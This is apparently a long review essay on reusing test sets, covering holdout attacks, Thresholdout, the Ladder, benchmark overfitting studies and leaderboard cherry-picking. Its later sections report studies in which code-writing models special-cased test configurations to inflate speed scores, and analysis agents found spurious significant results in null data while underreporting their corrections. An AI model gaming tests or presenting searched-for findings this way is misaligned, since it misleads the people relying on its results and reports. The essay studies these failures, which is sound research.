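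A researcher could use DISCO to narrow a claim by entering each narrower version as a new hypothesis. Each version would start with an e-value of 1, need fresh queries and add to the total that sets the cut-offs. But an agent that sees only "weak evidence" can't study why a claim failed, and studying the failure is the main reason to expect the next claim to be better. The restriction did not hurt DISCO's performance in these tasks. On text, it made 8.9 true discoveries per run with coarse feedback, compared with 5.3 for the version that showed the agent everything, though the weaker guarantee may explain part of the gap. On images, the two versions did about equally well. Madras and colleagues leave open whether a similar guarantee could cover an agent that modifies a hypothesis partway through or reuses its data.

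## How feedback from a test set weakens later tests

An error budget is simplest to apply when every claim is tested on fresh data, but fresh data can be expensive. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that a researcher who splits one data set among $m$ analyses has only about one $m$-th of it for each. In practice, researchers often reuse the same holdout, the data they set aside for testing. This is adaptive analysis, in which earlier results on some data influence what the researcher tests next on the same data. How much it weakens later tests depends mainly on what the researcher learns from the earlier ones.

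### Fixed questions and adaptive questions

Suppose a holdout has $n$ items, and a researcher uses it to measure the accuracy of $k$ classifiers, such as truth probes. If the researcher chose all $k$ classifiers without using the holdout, the chance that a given score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$, by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that any of the $k$ scores is off by that much is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this total to 5% gives

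$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

The possible error therefore grows only like $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$, so a researcher can ask a great many questions of one holdout.

If earlier scores influence later classifiers, the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, show this with an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. Here is a slightly stronger version of it, with 100 classifiers and 1,000 true-or-false items:

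1. Create 100 classifiers that answer every item by tossing a coin.
2. Score each one on the holdout. If it scores below 50%, reverse all its answers, so that 48% becomes 52%.
3. Build a final classifier that answers each item by a majority vote of the 100.

A coin-tossing classifier typically scores a little over one percentage point above or below 50%. Reversing those below 50% raises the average score to 51.3%. The number of correct votes per holdout item, out of 100, then averages about 51.3 with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. The final classifier's accuracy is therefore about 60% on the holdout, but it is still guessing at random on new items, where its accuracy is 50%. Hardt and Recht discard the classifiers that score below 50% instead of reversing them, which would give about 57% on the holdout.

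When $k$ is small compared with $n$, the attack inflates the score by about $\sqrt{k/n}\,/\,\pi$. With 1,000 items, the two cases compare as follows:

| Number of classifiers | Largest error if the researcher fixed them in advance (95% confidence) | Average error from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 29 points |
| 10,000 | 8.0 points | 49 points |

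In the last row, the researcher has worked out nearly all of the hidden answers.

A Bonferroni correction for the number of tests doesn't fix this problem. If the real accuracy is 50%, a score of 600 out of 1,000 has a p-value below one in a billion. Multiplying that by 101, for the 100 coin-tossers and the final classifier, still leaves it below one in a million. The correction fails because the researcher couldn't have listed the final classifier beforehand, but used the holdout results to choose it from a vast number of possible combinations.

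The attack works even if the researcher learns only whether each classifier scored above or below 50%, so hiding the exact scores is not enough to make reuse safe.

### When the researcher learns only that a claim failed

Reusing a holdout is much safer if the researcher learns only whether each claim passed and stops at the first pass. Suppose someone else keeps the holdout and answers only "pass" or "fail". The researcher submits $C_0$, then $C_1$ if $C_0$ fails, and continues until a claim passes or they have submitted $s$ claims.

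The researcher tests $C_2$ only if the first two results are "fail, fail". No other history leads to a third test, so the results determine only where the researcher stops, not which claim comes third. In principle, the researcher could have written down the whole series of claims before anyone opened the holdout, by assuming each claim would fail and deciding what to try next.

The researcher has therefore, in effect, fixed the claims in advance, so a Bonferroni correction is enough. Testing each of the $s$ claims at a level of $0.05/s$ keeps the total risk of a false pass to at most 5%, and stopping early can only lower it. The levels don't have to be equal, so the halving budget for an open-ended series of claims works both on a single holdout and on fresh data.

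Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) turn this into a procedure in *The Generic Holdout*. The researcher splits the data into an exploration set and a holdout, and never looks at the holdout. They can use the exploration set however they like, including reading every mistake a probe makes on it. When they have a claim, they specify a test and its significance level, and learn only whether the claim passes on the holdout. Nakkiran and Błasiok use the same thought experiment of pretending that every claim has failed, but they don't recommend writing out the full list, because each claim may take weeks of work. With the Generic Holdout, the researcher works on another claim only if the previous one fails.

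This means that reusing a holdout takes surprisingly little extra data. Suppose each claim is that a probe is over 90% accurate on some kind of statement, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of passing if the real accuracy is 95%. For simplicity, assume every claim covers all the statements in the holdout, as when the researcher tries a different probe each time.

| Attempts allowed | Level for each test | Statements needed in one reused holdout | Statements needed with fresh data for every attempt |
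|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 0.5% | about 350 | about 3,500 |
| 100 | 0.05% | about 520 | about 52,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | about 690 | about 690,000 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts raises the required size of the reused holdout by only about 170 statements. If a claim covers only one topic, the researcher needs the full required number of statements on that topic.

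The stopping rule matters as much as the limit on feedback. Nakkiran and Błasiok prove that if a researcher may try $s$ claims and stops after $r$ passes, the chance of accepting any false claim is at most $s^r$ times the level of each test. With ten attempts at the 0.5% level, the bound is 5% for a researcher who stops at the first pass but 50% for one who continues to a second. The majority-vote attack relies on about 50 "passes" at a bar of 50%, so the bound gives no protection. If the coin-tossing classifiers had to pass a proper test at a strict level, nearly all of them would fail, and the researcher would have almost nothing to combine.

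### What a score gives away

If the researcher also sees scores, the series of claims is no longer fixed. Suppose the pass mark is 188 out of 200. A failed claim can have any of 188 scores, from 0 to 187, and the researcher might respond to each with a different second claim. The same is true of each second claim, so there are up to 188 × 188 = 35,344 possible third claims. Hardt and Recht picture this as a tree, with a branch for every answer the researcher might receive. The researcher follows only one path, but a correction has to cover every claim in the tree because the path depends on the data.

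Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a general rule based on description length, the number of bits needed to write down the feedback. Suppose the feedback is one of $M$ possible messages, and that the claim the researcher would test after any given message has at most a chance $\beta$ of passing falsely. Then

$$P(\text{false pass}) \le M\beta$$

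because the chances for the $M$ possible claims add up to at most this. Feedback that takes $b$ bits to write down has at most $2^b$ possible values, so each extra bit can double the risk.

This bound can be close to the true risk. For the researcher who tests the best of six topics on the same scores, the only feedback that matters is which topic did best, so there are six possible messages. The bound is therefore 6 × 3.2%, or about 19%, and the true risk is 18%.

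The table shows how many claims a Bonferroni correction would have to cover if the researcher may try up to ten and stops at the first one that passes.

| What the researcher sees after each failure | Claims to cover | Statements needed in the holdout |
|---|---|---|
| "Fail" | 10 | about 350 |
| "Near miss" or "clear failure" | 1,023 | about 690 |
| The exact score | More than $10^{20}$ | about 5,000 |
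| Which statements the probe got wrong | Too many to correct for | No number is enough |

A small amount of extra feedback is manageable, and DISCO's coarse ratings of the evidence also limit how much earlier results can influence an agent. But once the researcher sees exact scores, correcting for reuse takes more statements than ten fresh sets of 350 would. The fresh sets are also more useful, because the researcher can study every mistake in one before collecting the next.

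In the last row, a larger holdout doesn't help, even if the researcher has read through the mistakes only once. Each extra statement doubles the number of possible patterns of right and wrong answers, but it makes a perfect score only about 1.1 times less likely for a probe that is 90% accurate. The correction therefore grows faster than the evidence can.

These figures describe the worst case, in which every score would lead to a different claim. The correction depends on how many different claims the researcher might have made, and few researchers would respond to a score of 171 differently from a score of 172. A researcher who had written down a rule beforehand, such as "if the score is below 170, restrict the claim to geography", would need a much smaller correction. Without such a rule, no one, including the researcher, can say how large the correction should be.

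### Adding noise to the answers

Researchers often want numbers back from a holdout, and adding random noise to those numbers can make this safer. The majority-vote attack combines many tiny hints about individual items, and noise can hide those hints. Dwork and colleagues base their methods on differential privacy, a standard developed to protect personal data. It requires that changing any one item in the data barely changes the probability of any answer. A claim based on such answers can't depend much on the quirks of particular items, so it should do about as well on new data.

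Dwork and colleagues (2014) show that exact averages support only about as many adaptive questions as there are items in the data, while averages with added noise support roughly the square of that number. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) describes the same improvement in terms of worst-case error, which falls from $\sqrt{k/n}$ to roughly $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ for $k$ questions about $n$ items. Ignoring constants, the error for 10,000 questions about 10,000 items would fall from 1 to 0.1.

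Thresholdout, from the 2015 paper, saves more of the holdout by using it only when necessary. The researcher has full access to a training set and submits questions that have an average as their answer, such as the accuracy of a classifier. For each question, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It checks whether the gap between them exceeds a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, plus some random noise.
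3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training average. The researcher could have calculated this already, so they learn only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, the researcher has overfitted to the training set. Thresholdout returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who used a holdout set to help choose attributes for a classifier. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 items, and each item had 10,000 attributes and a label, all random, so no classifier could really do better than 50%. The analyst followed a common strategy of keeping attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combining the best 500 in a vote. On an ordinary holdout, the resulting classifier scored over 63%. The analyst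 had not meant to exploit the holdout, but choosing attributes with it fitted the classifier to chance patterns in that set.

When Thresholdout replaced the ordinary holdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, enough for an accuracy of about 61% at best. The analyst still found a good classifier, so the noise Thresholdout adds had not hidden the real pattern.

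The formal guarantee is much weaker than this performance. It allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit stays below roughly the square of that size. But the theorem requires nearly 14 million holdout items to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the answers to 100 questions are within 10 percentage points of the true values when up to ten of the questions overfit. If the researcher fixed the 100 questions in advance, about 415 items would be enough. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they ran the experiment with less noise than the proof requires.

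The threshold also limits how precise the answers can be. For the truth probe, an error of 4 points is as large as the gap between the claim of "over 90%" and the pass mark of 94%. Thresholdout helps a researcher avoid being badly misled while exploring, but it is too imprecise to decide a close case.

### The Ladder

In machine learning competitions, teams submit predictions many times and a public leaderboard shows their scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the team can't learn from small fluctuations.

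Their proof also works by counting bits. If the margin is 5 percentage points, a team's score can improve only about 20 times. Everything the team has seen can be described by listing when each improvement happened and what the new score was. For 1,000 submissions, that list takes at most about 360 bits, while a list of every exact score on a 4,000-item test set could take about 12,000.

Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that automatically sets the margin at roughly the size of a chance difference between two submissions. They ran the majority-vote attack on 4,000 hidden labels against both this version and the scoring method of Kaggle, a company that hosts competitions. Under Kaggle's method, random guesses appeared to improve greatly, while the Ladder's error was no larger than luck in the best single guess would explain. They then used the Ladder to recalculate the leaderboard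 for a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant, so the protection had little effect on honest teams.

As with Thresholdout, the guarantee is weaker than the experiment suggests. The Ladder's worst-case error is on the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

which, ignoring constants, is about 16 points for 1,000 submissions and 4,000 labels. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness to the method and improved the rate at which the error shrinks from $1/n^{1/3}$ to $1/n^{0.4}$.

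The Ladder would suit a researcher who keeps adjusting a probe to raise its accuracy on the same statements. It suits narrowing less well because a score on geography isn't comparable with a score on all topics, and accuracy isn't comparable with AUC. The Generic Holdout avoids this problem by comparing each claim with that claim's own standard instead of the previous best score.

### Limits on any method

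Noise and other safeguards can't keep a holdout usable forever if researchers need accurate numerical answers to any question they choose. Hardt and Ullman (2014) prove in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no method with realistic computing time can guarantee accurate answers to more than about $n^3$ adaptive questions from $n$ items. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that some calculations are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse.

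Suppose an analyst knows the population the data came from, but not which items are in a holdout of $n$ items. The analyst's questions work like the watermarks a film company uses to trace a pirated copy to a customer. Each batch of about $n^2$ accurate answers reveals one item in the holdout. After about $n$ batches, the analyst knows nearly all of the items and can ask a question on which the holdout is badly unrepresentative of the population.

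Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about $n^2$ questions by finding a more efficient way to trace the items. The noisy averages of Dwork and colleagues essentially reach this limit, so there is little room for a better general method. If each item has at least on the order of $n^2$ attributes, the limit holds even with unlimited computing power.

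A researcher who narrows a claim a dozen times is far from a limit of this kind. Ignoring constants, $n^2$ is a million questions for a holdout of 1,000 items, and an honest researcher isn't trying to reconstruct the data. The limit could matter more for automated searches that involve huge numbers of questions about one data set. The Generic Holdout and the Ladder can handle far more than $n^2$ questions because neither gives an accurate number for every question.

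### Who keeps the holdout

All of these methods assume that the researcher can't look at the holdout. In AI research they often can, because the person making the claim usually has the test items on their own computer, and the evaluation software prints scores and wrong answers by default. A researcher could write a script that prints only "pass" or "fail", but nobody else would know whether they had also looked at the full results.

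Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that researchers could give journals a holdout without looking at it, then submit claims and receive one-word answers. For a large public data set, journals could instead withhold part of the data for a final check on papers that have passed ordinary review. Most claims should pass this check, but the same bound applies if $r$ counts failures instead of passes, so the holdout becomes unreliable only after it has caught several false claims.

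The keeper of a test set also has to know who is making each submission. Blum and Hardt's simplest version of the Ladder assumes each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the data needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Similarly, ten researchers who share a Generic Holdout and tell each other their results must count all their attempts together, and they must all stop when one of them gets a pass.

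The main scientific drawback of hiding the results is that the researcher can't find out why a claim failed on the holdout. They can study failures only in the exploration set, and a probe might fail on the holdout because of a kind of statement that the exploration set lacks. They also need separate data to estimate the accuracy of the version that passes, since its score on the holdout is probably too high. With 1,200 statements, for example, the researcher could use 500 for exploration, 350 for pass-or-fail tests of up to ten claims, and 350 to measure the accuracy of the one that passes.

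## Whether repeated use of benchmarks has misled in practice

Most researchers have never protected their test sets with added noise or one-word answers. They score model after model on the same public benchmark, see the exact results and use them to decide what to try next. If the worst case were typical, many published scores would be far too high. In 2019, several groups checked whether published scores were inflated in this way.

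### New photos for old image benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. Both test whether a model can name what a picture shows. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet has photos in 1,000. They took new pictures from the same sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested a decade's worth of models on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures and 10,000 new ImageNet photos.

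All the models did worse on the new pictures.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy on the old test set | Accuracy on the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best on the old test set | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG, a widely used design | 93.0% | 84.9% |
| ImageNet | Best on the old test set | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Chance in which new pictures were drawn could explain only about one point of these drops. The models ranked in almost the same order as on the old test sets. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.1 on the new ImageNet photos, so more accurate models lost less. If reuse had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from.

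Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. To test this, they made three ImageNet test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photos. The sets differed only in how often online workers had matched each photo to its category. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 12 points lower on the set with the least agreement among workers and 2 points higher on the set with the most.

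This makes reuse unlikely to be the main cause but doesn't rule it out. Reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would not have changed the models' ranking. Excluding that possibility would require old and new test sets drawn at random from the same data.

### The Kaggle contests

Kaggle's machine learning contests come close to that design. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into two parts, often of unequal size. It shows teams their scores on the public part during the contest and uses the private part only to decide the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*.

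Public and private scores nearly always matched closely. Of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions received 35,247 and had a public test set of 249,344 items. With that many submissions and that many true-or-false items, the majority-vote attack would inflate a score by about 12 points. In the real contest, public and private scores agreed closely even among the top 10% of submissions. In another large contest, the top submissions scored about one point too high on the public half.

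Five of these 34 contests had larger gaps. Roelofs and colleagues excluded them as outliers because the split was not random in one and the test data were very limited in the others. In one contest the public test set had only 90 items, and in another all the data came from seven people. Excluding them is reasonable when asking whether reuse spoils large benchmarks, but the theory predicts the most trouble with small test sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items as protection.

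### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that the models were very similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photos, while their accuracies alone would predict 62%. If a new model makes nearly the same mistakes as an old one, testing it adds little chance of a lucky score.

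Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could test on 50,000 ImageNet photos while keeping every score within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy, with 95% confidence. For models fixed in advance, a standard calculation gives about 257,000, and accounting for how similar the models' predictions are raises this about fourfold.

Reusing a test set also tends to cause less overfitting when each question has more possible answers. Learning that a true-or-false answer is wrong reveals the right one, but a wrong guess on ImageNet leaves 999 other categories. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* describes a deliberate attack on ImageNet that started from a good model's predictions. Its best version gained only about 3 points from 5,000 queries, while the majority-vote attack would gain about 10 points on the same number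 of true-or-false items.

A truth probe gives only two answers, so it lacks the protection that comes from having many possible answers. It may still be protected by the similarity of the probes if the researcher keeps testing slightly different ones on the same statements.

### Publishing the best of many private variants

The 2019 studies looked mostly at classifiers that people had designed and tuned. Chatbot Arena has been an influential ranking of chatbots, in which visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private models from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

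"The Leaderboard Illusion" shows that luck alone could improve a model's rank on Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the difference between the two copies' scores was within their margins of error. That is true, but a company that can hide the lower score benefits from this kind of error. If 27 identical models each had a margin of error of 21 points, about the same as these copies, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average.

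The two sides also disagree about how much companies gain. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although their summary gives about 100 points for ten variants. Arena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. These figures probably measure different things. Arena's gain can only be luck because it disappears with new votes, whereas part of the 50 points comes from finding a better model, since the simulated variants differed in real quality.

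Arena thinks it is good for companies to use the leaderboard to find their best model. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. This would reduce the effect of luck on the score but would not reveal the scores the company discarded. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, complained that an earlier reply from Arena had skipped over this cherry-picking of scores.

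New votes also can't show whether a model has improved in general or only at pleasing Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, which is built from Arena prompts. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be quite different.

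Nobody outside a company knows how many model variants it tried or how similar they were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculated how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. Under their assumptions, 27 similar variants require only as much correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. The top model's lead would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 11 variants. For it to remain significant with 27, the variants' scores would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for other uncertainties.

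Hidden variants hardly mattered for most of the leaderboard, because the leads were already too small to be statistically significant. Yang and Chen examined 394 cases in which one provider's model ranked just above another's, and only three of the leads were significant even without a correction.

### Searching for the best prompt

The wording of a prompt can change a model's score, so developers often run automated searches for the best one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a way to report the result, called SIREN. It starts after the search has ended, with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a new set of questions:

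1. Split the questions randomly into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on the first half, and give higher-scoring prompts more weight.
3. Calculate the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half.
4. Repeat with ten different splits and average the results.

SIREN was tested on maths and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with 11 open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets. The table shows how far, in percentage points, three ways of reporting the result differed from the reference score.

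| Questions and search method | Best prompt, scored on the questions used to pick it | Best prompt, scored on the other half | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The gap of one to three points between ordinarily reported scores and the reference score does not necessarily show that ordinary reporting exaggerates by that much, or that SIREN fixes it. The reference score uses SIREN's own weighting, which is so even that a prompt 10 points more accurate than another gets only about 11% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist. The best prompt is better than that average, and someone who plans to use only that prompt would want to know its own accuracy.

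The difference between the first two columns is a better guide to how much luck inflates the winner's score. It is between 0.7 and 0.9 points in all four rows, which is small but can matter when deciding whether the search helped at all. Judged against the same reference, reporting the winner's score led to the right conclusion on that question in 109 of 176 cases, compared with 167 for SIREN. Some of the 67 errors from reporting the winner's score again come from the choice of reference.

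### Programs written to fit the test

Reuse did much more damage when language models could write code in response to their scores. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, in 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, the model rewrote the program and was told how fast and correct it was on a few test configurations, such as input sizes. The new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final program on a configuration the search had never used.

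The models made the programs at least 5% faster in 53 cases. In 16 of these, or 30%, the improvement did not carry over to the new configuration.

| What went wrong | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program was tuned for the tested configurations and slow on others | 9 | 8.1 times the original speed on the tests, 0.9 times on the new configuration |
| The program gave wrong results on the new configuration | 2 | 36.5 times the original speed on the tests |
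| The method suited only the kind of data in the tests | 3 | 6.9 times the original speed on the tests, 1.02 times on the new data |
| The original program was already near the hardware's limit | 2 | 1.26 times the original speed on the tests, unchanged on the new configuration |

The last two cases are harmless, which leaves 14 real failures. Many of the programs checked which configuration they were running on and used fast code only for the tested ones. The instructions asked for code that worked in general, and no one had told the models to game the test.

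Some programs passed the final test because three task descriptions accidentally revealed the new configuration, and models wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed the hints and repeated those tasks, the special code that depended on the hints disappeared. In one case, the program's speed on the new configuration fell from 2.3 to 0.7 times the original.

The 30% figure is rough, because Gallego used one type of chip and ran each model once per task. The new configurations were also deliberately chosen to differ from the old ones, so this was a harder test than Kaggle's random split. But the programs were supposed to handle such differences, and a score based on a few known configurations could not show whether they did.

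### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. The 2019 image studies support claims that one model is better than another, provided the gap is not tiny, but they give much less support to claims that a model reaches a fixed level of accuracy, and most narrowed claims are of this kind. For example, VGG would have passed a test of "over 90% on CIFAR-10" with the old pictures and failed it with the new ones, even though its rank among the models did not change.

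Automated search alone does not make benchmark results misleading. Mania and colleagues also examined an automated search for image classifier designs, and the designs it tried were right or wrong on the same pictures about 97.5% of the time. That search could only produce variations on one kind of model. A language model writing code can produce a much wider range of programs, including ones that treat every test configuration as a special case.

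The amount of feedback and the size of the test also matter. A Kaggle team typically saw one score based on thousands of items, whereas Gallego's models received separate results for each of about three configurations. By Gallego's version of the bit-counting argument, guaranteeing a score to within a tenth of its range after ten rounds would require about 530 configurations if the feedback showed only whether each version was better, and about 67,000 with the feedback the models actually received.

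A researcher who reads every statement a probe got wrong resembles Gallego's models more than a Kaggle team. The researcher can't write special code for those statements but can narrow the next claim to exclude them.

### Choosing the questions instead of the model

None of these studies followed researchers who narrowed a claim after it failed. In the Kaggle contests, teams changed their models while the questions and the scoring rule stayed the same. Someone who narrows a claim to geography keeps the model and changes the questions, so the reassuring results don't directly apply.

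Choosing the best of several topics also lacks the protection that similarity provides when choosing among models. Suppose a researcher tests six truth probes on the same 200 statements. Each has a real accuracy of 90%, and any two are both right or both wrong on 97% of the statements. The best score will be about 1.1 percentage points too high on average. If the researcher instead tests one probe on six topics, each with 200 statements and a real accuracy of 90%, the best topic's score will be about 2.6 points too high on average, because the topics have no statements in common.

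Narrowing a claim also leaves fewer questions to test it. A benchmark with 10,000 questions meets the minimum that Roelofs and colleagues suggest, but if it covers 50 topics equally, a claim about one topic rests on 200 questions. The benchmark may be large enough to compare models safely but too small for someone who searches it for a topic on which one model does well.

Collecting new geography statements removes the luck, but the result still depends on how the researcher collects them. Recht and colleagues changed average accuracy by 14 points by selecting different correctly labelled photos from the same pool. That is about as large as the whole range in accuracy among the ImageNet models newer than AlexNet. Geography statements could vary just as much in difficulty, from capital cities to the lengths of minor rivers. A researcher who registers "over 90% on geography" should also register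 where the new statements will come from and how they will be chosen, because an easier set could turn a fail into a pass.

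## Whether the failed attempts can be seen and counted

Most corrections for narrowing depend on how many claims a researcher tested or could have tested. A failed clinical trial is hard to hide completely because it involves hundreds of patients and their doctors, whereas a failed analysis by an AI agent can cost less than two cents and leave no trace outside the researcher's computer.

### What agents report when there is nothing to find

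In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave AI coding agents data from simulated trials of a program meant to help people find work. The data covered nine outcomes, such as employment, earnings and debt, measured after 6 and 12 months, and the program had no effect on any of them. The researchers asked each agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study. Each agent did this on about 100 datasets.

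| Agent | Reports with a p-value of 0.05 or less |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

An agent that tested each of the 18 measurements once and reported the smallest p-value would get a false pass about 60% of the time if the results were independent. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests. The agents could run many more tests by restricting the sample or adjusting for people's age, education and so on.

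The request for a compelling finding encourages this kind of search, although the prompt also told the agents to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory it was. Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three published economics experiments and either shuffled the real treatment or invented one that nobody received. Luna did much the same with these data and reported a significant effect in 97% of cases.

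### Search that reviewers can't see

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents four research questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent received one of two opposing beliefs about the answer, but they all had the same data and the same instruction to analyze it rigorously. Every agent tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

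In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap grew as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and it grew again when they chose what to report. In an earlier study, 42 human research teams analyzed the same immigration data, and estimates from teams with opposing views differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. Even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real link, a gap of 0.8 points remained.

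A different AI model passed 86% of these 160 reports, and a majority of three reviewers with PhD-level training passed 31 of a sample of 40. Both judged a summary of the final analysis, which can be sound even if the agent picked it from 100 analyses because of its result. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

The effect of the assigned beliefs may not hold for newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the original experiment, but with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief. However, GPT-6-Luna also found a significant effect in 98% of datasets with no effects, so an agent that resists a political slant can still search for significance.

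Some automated systems select results by design. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, audited two systems that run experiments and write papers about them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, classifying sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training data. Neither system trained on the test data, but both chose which experiments to report using an internal score that took test results into account. They favored experiments that did well on the test set even when the training or validation results were weak. The researcher who picks geography because it scored best of six topics is also selecting by test results.

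Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect such problems. Given only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. They recommend that journals require the logs and code for AI-generated research.

Logs make an agent's search much easier to see than a human's, since few people write down every analysis they try. But the logs only cover the runs the researcher hands over. Someone could run an agent 20 times for about $34 and submit the paper, code and complete log from only the run with the best result.

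### Why an agent's own count is not enough

The agents in the simulated trial often counted their own tests and corrected for them. Opus, Sonnet and Sol did this for nearly all of their significant findings, with a median of more than 300 tests. Luna did it for only 58% of its own.

Readers could easily miss these corrections. No agent gave the corrected p-value as its main result, and depending on the agent, only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings mentioned it in their opening.

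The counts are also the wrong ones to use. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Sol the survey of 410 fast-food restaurants that the economists David Card and Alan Krueger had used to study a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage. Sol found an effect on employment with a p-value of 0.027. It counted 26 tests and applied Holm's method, which raised the p-value to 0.70.

When Gunsilius and colleagues reran Sol on random parts of the data, its count of tests ranged from 6 to 194. The size of the correction therefore depended on the data, which is the forking-paths problem again. A valid list would have to include every analysis Sol would have reported if the data had come out differently. Sol's list of 26 tests was too short to be valid, although correcting for those 26 was enough to make the finding non-significant. The repeat runs alone produced 129 different analyses, and a Bonferroni correction for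 just 38 would raise the p-value from 0.027 to 1.

### Replaying the agent

An AI agent is a program, so a researcher can reset it and run it again on different data. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value without knowing what the agent tried. Once the agent has reported an analysis with a p-value of $u$, the researcher does the following:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data, each perhaps a tenth of the full size.
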